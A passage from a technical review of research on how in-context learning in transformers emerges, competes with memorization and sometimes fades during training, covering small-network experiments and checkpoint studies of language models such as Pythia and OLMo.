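- **Faster memorizing.** They told the second MLP which chain each sequence came from, so the network did not have to work this out from the context. K₁\* rose about tenfold.

The first change left the network's capacity unchanged, so it is more direct evidence for the role of speed than a comparison between networks of different sizes, where capacity and speed can change together.

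Gibson and colleagues estimated K₂\*, the number of chains above which generalization should last. They measured how long networks kept generalizing before their training loss fell below that of the best generalizing predictor, which requires some memorization. The curve they fitted to these times goes to infinity at about 7,000 chains, which is their estimate of K₂\*.

A second estimate came from individual chains. Above about 256 chains, the network could memorize only some of them, and the share it memorized fell steadily as the number of chains increased. If this trend continued, the share would reach zero at about 5,000 chains. Both estimates are extrapolations, but they agree fairly well.

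A rough calculation supports the idea that capacity matters at the second threshold but not at the first. The transformer has about 100,000 parameters, which could store about 200,000 bits at 2 bits each. Each chain has 90 free probabilities. At 16 bits per probability, 94 chains take about 135,000 bits and would fit, while 7,000 chains would take about 10 million bits, fifty times the capacity. The network can use much less precision, because a stored chain is useful as soon as it improves on an estimate from a sequence of at most 256 states. But 7,000 chains would leave only about 0.3 bits per probability. The network's memorizing solution can then become worse than its generalizing one, in which case further training would no longer favour memorization.

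The drift towards memorizing that Wurgaft and colleagues observed in regression makes it uncertain whether generalization lasts above K₂\*. Their networks trained on 256 or 512 tasks moved closer to both predictors over 100,000 steps, but approached the memorizing one faster. Wurgaft and colleagues think memorization would probably dominate eventually at every task diversity they examined. A second threshold could still exist, because networks below K₂\* would be expected to drift in this way. To test this, researchers would need to train networks on more tasks than the estimated K₂\*, for long enough to see whether the drift stops.

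Gibson and colleagues also examined what limits memorization. In the memorizing part of the network, the first MLP encodes each pair of neighbouring states, the second attention layer averages these codes into a *task vector* that identifies the chain, and the second MLP uses this vector and the current state to make a prediction. The researchers built a reduced network with only these operations and measured how many chains it could memorize before it did worse than the generalizing predictor.

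Making the first MLP deeper barely changed this number, while removing a hidden layer from the second MLP cut it to about a tenth. For task vectors with fewer than 100 entries, the number grew roughly exponentially with their length. Recognizing a chain was therefore fairly easy, and retrieving the right probabilities for it was the main difficulty. In the full transformer, the embedding width limits the length of the task vector, so a wider embedding or a deeper second MLP should raise K₂\*.

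A longer task vector can also help the network generalize. A vector of about 100 numbers or more has room for the probability of every possible transition between the ten states. With vectors this long and a very large number of training chains, the reduced network came close to the best generalizing predictor, although it had no induction head. With few chains, it memorized them even when the vectors were this long. The same parts of a network can therefore learn either solution, which limits how far Nguyen and Reddy's picture of two independent parts applies to deeper transformers.

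## How depth and width affect the loss of in-context learning during training

A network that has learned to use its context can lose this ability if training continues. Singh and colleagues varied depth and embedding width separately to see whether larger networks keep it longer. Extra layers made no consistent difference, but networks with wider embeddings lost the ability more slowly.

### Adding layers

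The experiment used the Omniglot image-label task with 1,600 characters. The default network had 12 layers and an embedding width of 64. Singh and colleagues trained each version with two random seeds, usually for 50 million steps of 32 sequences. Over that time, each character was the query about a million times. Chan and colleagues had stopped after 500,000 steps, or about 10,000 queries per character, before ICL reached its peak.

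There are more than 10²⁷ possible sequences, so a network almost never saw the same one twice. But the characters and their labels recurred often, so the network had many chances to memorize them.

Neither the peak accuracy of ICL nor the timing of the peak followed a clear trend with depth. A network with 18 layers had a lower peak than the one with 12. After the peak, accuracy declined about equally steeply at every depth.

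Adding layers gives a network more storage. If the MLP width was the usual four times the embedding width, going from 12 to 18 layers added about 300,000 weights to the original 590,000. But the 1,600 labels contain only about 17,000 bits of information, so the 12-layer network already had far more storage than it needed to memorize them. The result therefore doesn't show how extra layers would affect a network that is short of storage.

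### Widening the embedding

Adding layers does not widen the residual stream. When Singh and colleagues widened the embedding, which also widened the residual stream, in-context learning reached a higher peak and declined more gradually.

In-context learning and in-weights learning may compete for room in the residual stream. Both strategies use the stream to pass information between layers, and they would interfere with each other where that information overlaps. A wider stream would reduce the interference.

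Competition alone doesn't explain why IWL replaces in-context learning. The researchers suspect that the cause is imperfect matching. Attention always puts a little weight on the wrong examples, so copying a label from the context may never become quite as reliable as recalling it from the weights.

A wider embedding could also simply make a network better at ICL, with no competition involved. To check this, the researchers trained networks of different widths on data that allowed only one strategy:

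- **ICL only.** The labels changed from sequence to sequence, so there was nothing to memorize. Wider networks were not consistently better.
- **IWL only.** The context never contained the query's character, so there was nothing to copy. Wider networks were consistently better.

Since width did not reliably improve ICL by itself, Singh and colleagues conclude that it probably helps in the mixed setting by reducing competition.

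They also applied weight decay to one part of the network at a time. ICL still faded when they applied it only to the attention layers, but lasted longer when they applied it to the MLP layers or to the image encoder, which turns each drawing into a vector. They interpret this as further evidence that ICL and IWL compete, because penalizing the layers thought to store most of the information holds back IWL and leaves ICL in place.

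### Do the controls establish competition?

The controls rule out a simple competition between ICL and IWL in which whichever is learned faster wins. If that were the case, wider networks should have lost ICL sooner, because they were better at IWL and no better at ICL, but they lost it more slowly.

The evidence that in-context learning and memorization compete specifically for space in the residual stream is weaker. Singh and colleagues did not measure how much of the stream each strategy used. Widening the embedding also enlarges the attention layers and, in most transformers, the MLPs, so any of these changes could have produced the benefit.

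The weight-decay result shows that limiting memorization protects ICL. But this would be expected under any account in which memorization displaces ICL, whether or not the two share space. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, for example, ICL can fade even though attention and the MLP share no parameters or internal space.

Nguyen and Reddy's explanation also has a gap. In their model, ICL fades only if weight decay acts on attention, but the networks in the Omniglot experiment lost ICL without any weight decay. Moderate weight decay on all the weights stopped the decline for as long as the researchers trained. With much stronger weight decay, ICL faded again, even though accuracy on queries with no matching example stayed close to zero. Memorization may therefore not be the only cause of ICL loss.

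The ICL-only control also assumes that IWL only competes with ICL, and therefore that removing IWL from the data removes nothing that ICL needs. Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that this assumption is wrong.

### A late strategy that still uses the context

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues looked inside a much smaller network to find out what replaces ICL. It had two attention layers, no MLPs and an embedding width of 64. The training images showed 12,800 characters, most of them made by rotating and flipping the originals, and each context had only two image-label pairs.

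Suppose the query is the character whose label is 417, and the context shows two other characters, one labelled 417 and one labelled 82. The network can't copy the label of a matching picture, because neither picture matches. By the end of training, it still chose the correct label over the other one 98.7% of the time. When neither label in the context was correct, it almost never produced the correct answer. Even after much longer training, its accuracy was only 0.08%, compared with 0.008% by chance.

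So the network had stored something about each character, but could use it only to choose among the labels in its context. The researchers call this *context-constrained in-weights learning*. It probably takes less storage than full memorization. Identifying one of 12,800 labels takes 13.6 bits. A six-bit code for the right label would be enough to choose correctly between two labels about 99% of the time, since a wrong label would share the code only once in 64 cases.

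There was already a hint of this in the 2023 experiments, where Singh and colleagues found that their networks did better on queries with no matching example if the right label appeared somewhere in the context. The usual IWL test leaves that label out, which helps explain why IWL scores rose so slowly while ICL was disappearing.

Singh and colleagues swapped the labels of two familiar characters in the context to see which strategy dominated. A network using ICL gives the swapped label, while one using the late strategy gives the label from training. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, as the answers shifted from the swapped labels to the training labels.

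### How the two strategies help and hinder each other

In this small network, ICL depends on an induction head, as in Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain experiments. The network's first layer links each label to the picture before it, and the second layer copies the label whose picture matches the query.

The late strategy uses almost the same second layer, but the heads in the first layer switch from attending to the picture before each label to attending to the label itself. The second layer can then search for the label that training has linked to the query.

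The researchers confirmed this by swapping layers between stages of the same training run. When they put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, the network's behaviour hardly changed, except very early in training. They also froze the first layer at a given stage, and the balance between the strategies stayed as it was at that stage.

Because the strategies share a layer, one can help the other develop. A network trained from scratch on data that required in-context learning made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the trained second layer from an ordinary run and kept that layer fixed.

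That second layer came from a network that had used ICL earlier, so they repeated the test with a network that did not need ICL because it was trained only on data it could solve with the late strategy. They took its second layer at different stages of training, and only layers from between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences made ICL possible.

The help seems to go mainly one way. When the researchers stopped the first layer from attending to the previous token, ICL never appeared, but the late strategy developed almost as before. Once the late strategy was complete, moving the network to ordinary data did not produce ICL.

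Singh and colleagues summarize these relationships in a small mathematical model. It has four vectors, with **a** needed only for ICL, **d** only for the late strategy, and **b** and **c** for both. The loss is

(E_ICL + μ) × E_late + α‖**a**‖²‖**d**‖².

E_ICL measures how far the product of **a**, **b** and **c** is from its target, and E_late does the same for **d**, **b** and **c**. The last term penalizes having both **a** and **d**, which represents competition in the first layer. If μ is above zero, some loss remains even when ICL is perfect, but a perfect late strategy can bring the loss to zero. The researchers gave **d** 160 numbers and **a** only 20, so that the late strategy would take longer to learn. In simulations, ICL emerged first and then faded, but it persisted when μ was set to zero.

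Because the competition term is an assumption, the model can't show that trained networks have such a conflict, but it did lead to a useful experiment. In the model, setting μ to zero lets ICL eventually do as well as the late strategy. The researchers tried to achieve this by putting the query drawing itself in the context, instead of another drawing of the same character. This made matching easier, and ICL persisted in both the two-layer network and the 12-layer setup from 2023. The result supports the idea that imperfect matching puts ICL at a disadvantage. It may also explain why ICL doesn't fade without weight decay in Nguyen and Reddy's model, where the context always contains an exact copy of the query.

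These findings change how to interpret the earlier width experiments. Training on ICL-only data removes the strategy that competes with ICL, but that strategy also helps ICL emerge. The control therefore would not detect whether a wider embedding raises the peak of ICL by helping the shared parts form. In the small network, the two strategies also conflicted over what the first-layer heads attend to, which isn't obviously a problem of limited capacity. Singh and colleagues did not vary the width, so they don't show whether a wider network would resolve this conflict.

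A one-layer network learned the late strategy but never ICL, because an induction head of this kind needs two layers. The 12-layer network lost ICL far more slowly than the two-layer one, but this is weak evidence about the effect of depth because the two setups had different image encoders, context lengths and learning rates, and only the larger one had MLPs.

MLPs may also change which strategy the network ends up using. Adding them to the two-layer network gave similar main results. But with five drawings per character instead of 20, ICL faded and later returned. With fewer characters as well, the network memorized more without help from the context.

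### Wider networks on Markov chains

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) found that a wider embedding had the opposite effect. They trained two-layer transformers on 4 to 2,048 ten-state Markov chains, then tested them on new chains.

With an embedding width of 64, networks learned the best generalizing method, which counts transitions, if there were at least 64 chains. At intermediate numbers of chains, they later gradually returned to memorizing, much as in the Omniglot experiment. With a width of 256, the generalizing method appeared only with 1,024 chains or more.

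Quadrupling the width gives the layers 16 times as many parameters, and the threshold number of chains also rose by a factor of 16, as the capacity argument predicts. If each probability takes 16 bits and each parameter stores 2 bits, the chains at the threshold would fill about half of each network's storage. But the match could be a coincidence. Gibson and colleagues found that, in a very similar network, the lower threshold of about 94 chains moved when they changed only the speed of learning. Park and colleagues think the memorizing methods appear relatively sooner in a wider network, and also point out that it has more parameters to memorize with.

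Their conclusion depends on how long each network trains. They first gave networks of all widths 10,000 steps, and the larger ones did better on new chains. It looked as though a network had to reach a minimum size to generalize, as Kirsch and colleagues had reported. They then gave every network the same amount of computation, which they estimated as

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

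In this comparison, a network with 16 times the parameters gets about a sixteenth of the training steps, roughly 7,000 instead of 108,000. The apparent minimum size disappeared across widths from 32 to 256, and the smaller networks learned the generalizing method with fewer chains. The small networks in the first comparison had only needed more steps.

Park and colleagues argue that the same explanation accounts for Kirsch and colleagues' result. That is plausible, but they tested it on Markov chains, not on scrambled digits. Counting transitions between ten states is simple enough that even a narrow network may manage it, so harder tasks could still require a minimum network size. The two-layer network's failure to combine examples in modular arithmetic is separate evidence for such a minimum.

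The wide network's shorter training is unlikely to explain why it memorized more. It had time to generalize with 1,024 chains, so it presumably had time with 512.

Park and colleagues also varied the MLP width while keeping the embedding at 64 dimensions. With an MLP of only 16 units, 32 chains were enough for the network to generalize, but with 1,024 units, even 64 chains were no longer enough. Changing the number of attention heads to 1 or 16 made little difference. They had expected more heads to let several methods operate at once, but dividing 64 dimensions among more heads also makes each head smaller.

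### Comparing the two kinds of width

Wurgaft and colleagues, who varied only the MLP width, also found that wider networks memorized more. Their theory weighs each predictor's loss against its complexity, which is roughly the length of its shortest description. With many training tasks, the memorizing predictor is the more complex one, because its description has to list them all. A wider MLP lowers the penalty for complexity and so favours memorizing. Only one result on width is out of line with the rest:

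| Source | What grew | Task | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues (2023) | Embedding width | Characters and labels | Accuracy on reassigned labels during training | Higher peak of ICL and slower loss |
| Park and colleagues | Embedding width | Markov chains | Match to each method, and error on new chains | More memorizing |
| Park and colleagues | MLP width | Markov chains | Match to each method, and error on new chains | More memorizing |
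| Wurgaft and colleagues | MLP width | Urns, regression, items and labels | Relative distance to the two predictors | More memorizing |

A simple explanation would account for the first and last rows, but not the others. Widening the MLP would help memorization because the MLP stores information, and widening the embedding would let ICL persist alongside memorization because both use the embedding's space. The selective weight-decay results fit this explanation well.

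In the Markov-chain experiments, a wider embedding apparently favoured memorization even with the MLP width unchanged. If the MLP kept its default size of four times the embedding, the network with an embedding width of 256 had 1,024 MLP units. The widest MLP tested at an embedding width of 64 was the same size. With that many units, the network with the narrower embedding seems to have needed about 128 chains to generalize, and the one with the wider embedding needed 1,024 chains.

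Measuring training by computation instead of steps does not remove the conflict either. Singh and colleagues compared networks at equal numbers of steps. Each step takes more computation in a wider network, so if ICL fades more slowly per step in wider networks, the difference is even larger per unit of computation.

The amount to memorize may matter more. At 16 bits per probability, a Markov chain takes over a hundred times as much storage as a character's label. A wider embedding could both reduce interference and make memorization easier. Reduced interference may have mattered more for the labels, where storage was plentiful, and easier memorization for the chains, where storage was much tighter. This explanation would fit all four rows, but nobody has tested it. It also has to allow for the IWL-only control, in which wider networks memorized better even with plentiful storage.

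Differences between the measures could also explain part of the disagreement. The reassigned-label test measures whether a network *can* use its context, while relative distance measures which predictor it follows on the training tasks, where memory helps. A wider network might keep the ability to use its context but still rely on memory whenever possible. It would then score well on the first measure and look like a memorizer on the second. This could reconcile the results of Singh and colleagues with those of Wurgaft and colleagues, but not with those of Park and colleagues, whose networks also did badly on new chains.

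Separating these explanations requires an experiment that varies embedding width and MLP width independently on one task. Researchers could train networks with embedding widths of 64 and 128, each with 256 and 512 MLP units, on the image-label task. A fifth network with an embedding width of 96 and 64 MLP units would have as many weights per layer (49,152) as the network with an embedding width of 64 and 256 MLP units, so any difference between those two could not come from the parameter count. The researchers would need to train each network with many more than two seeds and repeat the experiment with far more characters to make storage scarce.

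The explanations predict different outcomes:

- **The two widths have different roles.** A wider embedding slows the loss of ICL at either MLP width, and a wider MLP speeds it up, however many characters there are.
- **The amount to memorize decides.** A wider embedding protects ICL when there are few characters but favours memorization when there are enough to strain the network's storage.
- **The measures differ.** Wider networks stay accurate on reassigned labels, but when two familiar characters have swapped labels, they increasingly answer with the labels from training.

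## What this implies for large language models, and what has been measured

The small experiments suggest four explanations for why a transformer relies on context or on memory. These explanations lead to different expectations about what happens when a language model grows or trains for longer.

| Account | More parameters | Longer training on the same tasks | More tasks | Longer context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
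| Limited capacity | More memorizing, because K\* rises | Little change once storage is full | Generalizing above K\* | No change in K\* |
| Learning speed | Depends on whether memorizing or ICL speeds up more | ICL can fade if weight decay acts on attention | Generalizing above K\* | More memorizing, if only one example in the context is useful |
| Loss against complexity | More memorizing | More memorizing | Memorizing comes later | Probably less memorizing |
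| Competition for embedding width | ICL lasts longer if the embedding widens | ICL fades | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

For context length, the capacity and learning-speed predictions follow from each account's formula for K\*.

According to Wurgaft and colleagues, training favours whichever predictor better balances low loss and low complexity. Longer training gives the loss more weight, so the memorizing predictor eventually replaces the generalizing one. More tasks make the memorizing predictor more complex, which delays the switch. Their account doesn't depend on any particular mechanism, since generalization was transient even in a one-layer transformer that never forms induction heads. The prediction for longer contexts is an inference. Extra examples bring the generalizing predictor closer to the truth, which reduces the memorizing predictor's advantage.

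The accounts disagree about larger models partly because a larger language model usually has a wider embedding, wider MLPs and more layers all at once. The extra storage would favour memorizing, while the wider embedding could help ICL persist alongside it. None of the accounts predicts the strength of either effect in a language model, so we can't infer from them which would be stronger.

Larger models are usually trained on more text, and new text brings new tasks. If the number of tasks grows in proportion to the text, and the text in proportion to the parameters, then under the capacity account K and K\* rise together, and a model ten times as large is no closer to memorizing all its tasks. Training a small model on extra text would raise K but not K\*, which should push the model towards generalizing. Repeating the same text would only give the model more time to memorize. Real training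 falls between adding entirely new text and repeating old text, because new text repeats much of what earlier text contained.

### Why ordinary text may protect in-context learning

In the small experiments, ICL fades when the same tasks recur until the network has memorized them. But a language model trains on far more text than it can store. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, a model with 32 billion parameters can hold about 115 billion bits, or about 0.02 bits per token if it trains on 4.9 trillion tokens. It can memorize common facts and phrases, but not most of the text.

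Text also contains many details that a model cannot have memorized, such as the name of a character in a new story. Only the context can supply these, so ICL keeps reducing the training loss. In the Omniglot task, by contrast, the network could eventually answer every training query from memory.

In their 2023 experiments, Singh and colleagues tested how the variety of the data affects the transience of ICL. With the number of characters fixed, going from 10 to 20 drawings of each raised the peak of ICL but made the later decline steeper. Adding more characters also raised the peak, but it made the decline gentler. They then compared two data sets of 256,000 image-label pairs each, one with 12,800 characters and 20 drawings of each, the other with 1,600 characters and 160 drawings of each. ICL was stronger and lasted longer on the set with more characters, possibly because each character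 appeared only an eighth as often.

They also made some characters more common than others, following a Zipf distribution. With an exponent of 1, ICL peaked much later and then declined slowly. With an exponent of 2, it never emerged. The difference is easy to see from the frequencies of 1,600 characters:

| Zipf exponent | Share of queries on the most common character | Share on the ten most common |
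|---|---|---|
| 0 (all equally common) | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 13% | 37% |
| 2 | 61% | 94% |

A network that memorizes ten labels can answer almost every query when the exponent is 2, but when the exponent is 1, rare characters still appear often enough for the network to benefit from the context. This agrees with the learning-speed account, in which the network keeps making errors that train attention if the exponent is 1 or less.

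Natural language has many different words, and their frequencies roughly follow a Zipf distribution. Singh and colleagues suggest that these properties may explain why nobody had documented transience in large language models. Weight decay, which slowed or stopped transience in their experiments, is also common in language-model training.

Azizian and Hasan (2025) argue from theory in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* that skewed distributions with many rare cases help a model pick the right task when conditions change, but hurt generalization, especially when data are scarce.

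Singh and colleagues also tried inputs closer to language. They took the vectors that represent tokens in Meta's LLaMA 1 language models and grouped them into 3,200 classes of five tokens each. They then trained a small transformer to learn arbitrary labels for these classes. Wherever ICL emerged, it later faded, and sooner than it had with the drawings. The transformer had half as many token-label pairs to learn as there were image-label pairs in the standard Omniglot setup, which could account for the faster decline. The experiment shows that using vectors from a language model doesn't prevent transience, but it doesn't test real text, because the sequences had the same artificial structure as before.

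*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, a 2026 paper, gives another reason to expect slow transience in language models. It argues that the generalizing solution is approximately a coarse version of the memorizing one, much as a smooth curve can approximate a jagged one. A network learning to memorize passes through the coarse version first and loses it as it fits finer details. If this also holds for language models, a model that can't fit most of its training text in detail may stay near the generalizing stage.

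### When memory becomes more accurate than context

The theory by Chan, Chen and colleagues predicts that ICL should fade for common items before rare ones. The gate in their model, g, weighs a predictor that uses only memory against one that uses only the labels in the context:

prediction = g × memory's prediction + (1 − g) × context's prediction.

The gate can take a different value for every input, and training moves it towards whichever predictor has the lower loss there. Memory improves each time an item appears. With C possible labels, after N appearances its loss is above the best possible by about

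(C − 1)/2 × ln N / N.

Imperfect matching limits how far the context predictor can improve. Chan, Chen and colleagues work through a case with ten labels, eight pairs in the context and items that have their usual label 99.9% of the time. If four of the eight pairs are irrelevant, the context predictor's loss is at least 0.127 by their formula. Without a small correction term, the memory predictor's loss is about 0.22 after 100 appearances, 0.13 after 200 and 0.04 after 1,000. The memory predictor therefore overtakes the context predictor by about the 200th appearance.

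In data with a Zipf exponent of 1, the thousandth most common item takes a thousand times as long to reach 200 appearances as the most common one. On this account, ICL can disappear for common items while remaining useful for rare ones. Small transformers behaved roughly this way. ICL faded sooner for common classes, lasted longer when there were 95 rare classes instead of five, and did not fade when the inputs were too noisy to memorize reliably.

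The theory doesn't explain transience when both predictors could do equally well, as in the Omniglot experiments of Singh and colleagues. Chan, Chen and colleagues leave that case open.

They also tested a real language model, Gemini Nano 1, which has 1.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it (trained it further after pretraining) on eight questions about where people live, four with real names and cities and four with invented ones. One answer was that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. After fine-tuning, the model answered all the questions with real names and cities correctly but got half of the invented ones wrong.

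The researchers then put a contradictory statement in front of each question, for example that Kaitlyn lives in the invented city of Kjheergg. The original model always gave the city in the prompt. The fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorized city instead, and even when it didn't, the memorized city had become more probable.

Chan, Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that ICL can be transient in real language models. The experiment does show that training can make a model rely less on its context, but only in a narrow case. The fine-tuning questions came without helpful context, so the model could only learn the answers by memorizing them, whereas in the small experiments on transience, ICL faded even though the context always contained the answer. The contradictory prompts also tested only the people in the fine-tuning data, so they don't show whether the model became worse at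 learning other things from context.

### Ability, preference and change over training

Studies of language models measure at least three things. Tests of *ability* measure whether a model can use its context when it has no other information to rely on. Tests of *preference* measure whether a model follows its context or what it has stored when the two conflict. *Transience* is a change in either one as training continues, so comparing finished models can't reveal it.

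Much of the older evidence on model size compares fully trained models. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in a prompt, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative". Larger models were more likely to follow the reversed labels. This tests whether a model favors the labels in the prompt over what it learned in training. Shi and colleagues (2024) proposed a theoretical explanation for the result in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*.

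In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin and colleagues (2023) found that as they made models smaller, recall of facts deteriorated before in-context learning did. This fits the idea that storing many facts takes more parameters than storing a procedure for using the context. It doesn't show that a smaller model would keep in-context learning for longer during training.

In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala and colleagues (2022) followed models over training and found that larger ones memorize their training text faster. This doesn't show that larger models lose in-context learning, because a model can memorize more text without losing that ability.

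Larger language models memorize faster, but they are also more likely to follow a prompt that contradicts what they learned in training, so these results don't support a simple rule that larger models rely more on memory. The capacity account predicts the faster memorization. The greater tendency to follow the prompt fits the idea that small models lack the room for both strategies, though none of these studies varied embedding width by itself.

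### In-context learning across training checkpoints

No study found so far shows a language model losing its general ability to learn from context during ordinary pretraining. Seven searches of the preprint server arXiv, for work on in-context learning, transience and the use of context across checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training), found only reports of narrower changes. The searches did not cover the wider web or look separately for research on overtraining, so they could have missed relevant work.

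*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), the earliest of the checkpoint studies, found no decline in learning from context. It measured how much better models predict the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This difference grew suddenly after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, a unit of loss, and then stayed constant for the rest of training. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. The difference was similar in models of many sizes.

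This measure doesn't necessarily track the ability to learn a task from examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, also tested models on prompts with ten worked examples and a new question, disabling different attention heads to see which mattered. Accuracy on these prompts depended mainly on *function-vector heads*, which carry a compact representation of the task, such as giving the opposite of a word. In most of the larger models, induction heads affected the 50th-to-500th-token measure more than function-vector heads did.

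Yin and Steinhardt followed seven models through eight checkpoints from Pythia, a set of openly released language models designed for studying training. The models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In every model, accuracy on the worked examples began to rise at around step 1,000, when induction heads appeared, and kept rising gradually until training ended at step 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 and continued to strengthen.

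Many of the function-vector heads started out as induction heads. Their induction scores fell as they changed roles, while the models became more accurate. A decline in induction heads therefore does not by itself show that a language model is losing ICL, even though these heads perform ICL in some small networks.

The Pythia models may have stopped training too early to show late changes. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) compares Pythia-1.4B with OLMo 1B, which trained on about ten times as many tokens. OLMo's ability to acquire new knowledge through further training rose until about 15% of the way through pretraining and then fell. Pythia's training ended before it reached a comparable point. Acquiring new knowledge this way is a different ability from ICL, but the comparison shows that a shorter run can miss a late decline.

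*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) follows two more recent models, OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, over longer training runs of about 4 trillion tokens. At every checkpoint, both could copy a label that occurred repeatedly in the prompt. In a harder test, each label occurred only once, and the model had to find the right one by its class. The 7-billion-parameter model could do this with 67% accuracy after 630 billion tokens and still favoured the right label at 3.9 trillion. The smaller model never learned to do it.

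This is the most direct evidence here that a kind of ICL can persist through heavy training, but it covers only thirty prompts of each type and two model sizes. The difference between the models again suggests that some forms of ICL need a minimum model size, although the models differ in both depth and width.

### Repeated reversals instead of a steady decline

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models preferred to learn from context or rely on stored associations at many checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Apertus, two openly released model families. They used eight data sets for classifying text by sentiment or topic, and reversed the labels in prompts of 24 to 100 examples. A model that learned from the examples would reverse its own answers too, while one that relied on stored associations would still call a happy review positive.

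During training, the OLMo 3 models repeatedly switched between these behaviours. On IMDB film reviews, small models kept giving the usual labels, whereas large models often followed the reversed ones. Wen and colleagues conclude from their wider set of tests that models with more parameters and more training generalize more often.

A different test gave the clearest numbers. Each prompt contained arithmetic problems whose answers were 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem whose answer broke the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 solved 81% of these final problems after 2.17 trillion training tokens, none after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. A wrong answer continues the pattern in the prompt, so right and wrong answers both use the context. This test therefore measures which information the model takes from its context, while only the test with reversed labels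 sets context directly against memory.

These reversals differ from the transience in the small experiments, because a model that had lost the ability at 2.19 trillion tokens could hardly have recovered it so completely 20 billion tokens later. The researchers also ruled out some simple explanations, since accuracy on ordinary prompts with correct labels was stable and a single extra training step barely changed the model's answers. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the reversals but didn't remove them.

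Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow solutions compete for limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training decide which one wins. They tested the role of the data by continuing to train one checkpoint on selected text. The model kept solving the arithmetic when the text was chosen to encourage general solutions, and kept following the pattern when it was chosen to encourage pattern-matching. Randomly chosen text produced more switching. This is good evidence that the data matter, but the experiment didn't vary capacity, so it doesn't show that the solutions compete for capacity.

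The switching also complicates the older comparisons between model sizes, because a model might follow reversed labels at one checkpoint and not at the next. Results can also differ between similar tasks. Across the same checkpoints, performance with reversed labels on IMDB had a correlation of only 0.43 with performance on SST-2, another collection of film reviews. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) found frequent reversals on ordinary benchmarks too, even late in training, so one drop near the end of a run is weak evidence of transience.

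### Loss of in-context learning for unseen words

In ordinary pretraining, the closest finding to transience concerns words the model has never seen. The grammar of a sentence such as "the gluck is wug" shows that "gluck" is a noun. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) replaced word vectors with random ones to test whether language models can use this kind of information. They call the ability *structural in-context learning*, because the model has to rely on the structure of the text rather than anything stored about the word.

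The researchers first studied the MultiBERTs, which are re-trained versions of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. At each checkpoint, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal vectors whether a word was a noun or an adjective. Accuracy on the random vectors rose early in training, then fell to chance.

The models also began to rely more on what they had stored about familiar words. In an odd sentence such as "the happy is dog", "happy" is in a noun's position but is usually an adjective. Over training, the classifier's answers shifted from the part of speech that fit the position to the word's usual one. This change in preference happened during ordinary pretraining and went in the same direction as in the Omniglot experiments. But recognizing parts of speech is a much simpler use of context than learning a new task from examples.

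Pythia-1.4B showed a similar decline on a logic task. The prompt stated that all X are Y and all Y are Z, and the model had to complete "all X are" with Z. With ordinary letters in all three places, accuracy rose to nearly 100% over training. When a random vector replaced X, accuracy rose early in training but later fell below chance, meaning the model usually preferred Y to Z.

The model could still use its context, since it kept improving with familiar letters. A more likely explanation is that it had learned to expect trained word vectors. In a smaller network, Anand and colleagues found that the trained vectors moved away from the random ones, and that structural ICL disappeared as the vectors came to store each word's part of speech.

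Brief fine-tuning could restore the ability. The researchers trained GPT-2 large, an older model from OpenAI, for 2,000 steps while replacing about a tenth of the tokens in each batch with random vectors. Accuracy with an unseen word rose from 2% to 93%, while accuracy with familiar letters stayed at about 92%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text left accuracy with unseen words well below chance.

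The finding matters in practice for words that are very rare in training, whose vectors stay close to their random starting values. A small network trained on highly skewed data memorized common words so thoroughly that its overall accuracy stayed high even though it failed completely on the rarest ones. A test that averages over ordinary text could miss such a failure.

### Does overtraining increase the risk?

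Singh and colleagues warned that transience could become a problem as developers train small models for longer. The usual reference point is Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, to make good use of a fixed amount of computation. Developers who overtrain a small model exceed this ratio, which is an inefficient way to train, because the small model is cheaper to run.

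The models in the checkpoint studies went well beyond it:

| Model | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 20 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 43 |
| OLMo 3 and Apertus | about 180 to 1,800 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | about 560 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | about 4,000 |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | about 4,300 |

The Pythia figures assume that every model was trained on about 300 billion tokens. The OLMo 3 and Apertus figures are converted from the range Wen and colleagues report, 9 to 90 times the Chinchilla amount. The smallest Pythia model is one of the most heavily overtrained in the table, yet its accuracy on worked examples was still rising at the end of training. This is some evidence that overtraining does not quickly reduce ICL, though such a small model has little ICL to lose.

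These figures are hard to compare with those from the small experiments. The 12-layer Omniglot network has about 590,000 weights in its layers and processed about 27 billion tokens over 50 million steps, or 46,000 tokens per weight. That is more than ten times the highest figure in the table. But the network predicted only one label per sequence of 17 tokens, while a language model predicts nearly every token. The Omniglot network therefore made about 2,700 predictions per weight, fewer than the two most overtrained language models.

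How many times a model is trained on each task may matter more than either count. Every Omniglot character appeared as the query about a million times, always with the same label. In text, some facts and patterns recur even more often, while many others appear only a few times. If so, overtraining on new text would risk weakening ICL mainly where the model already has a reliable stored answer, and much less where the answer depends on new information in the prompt.

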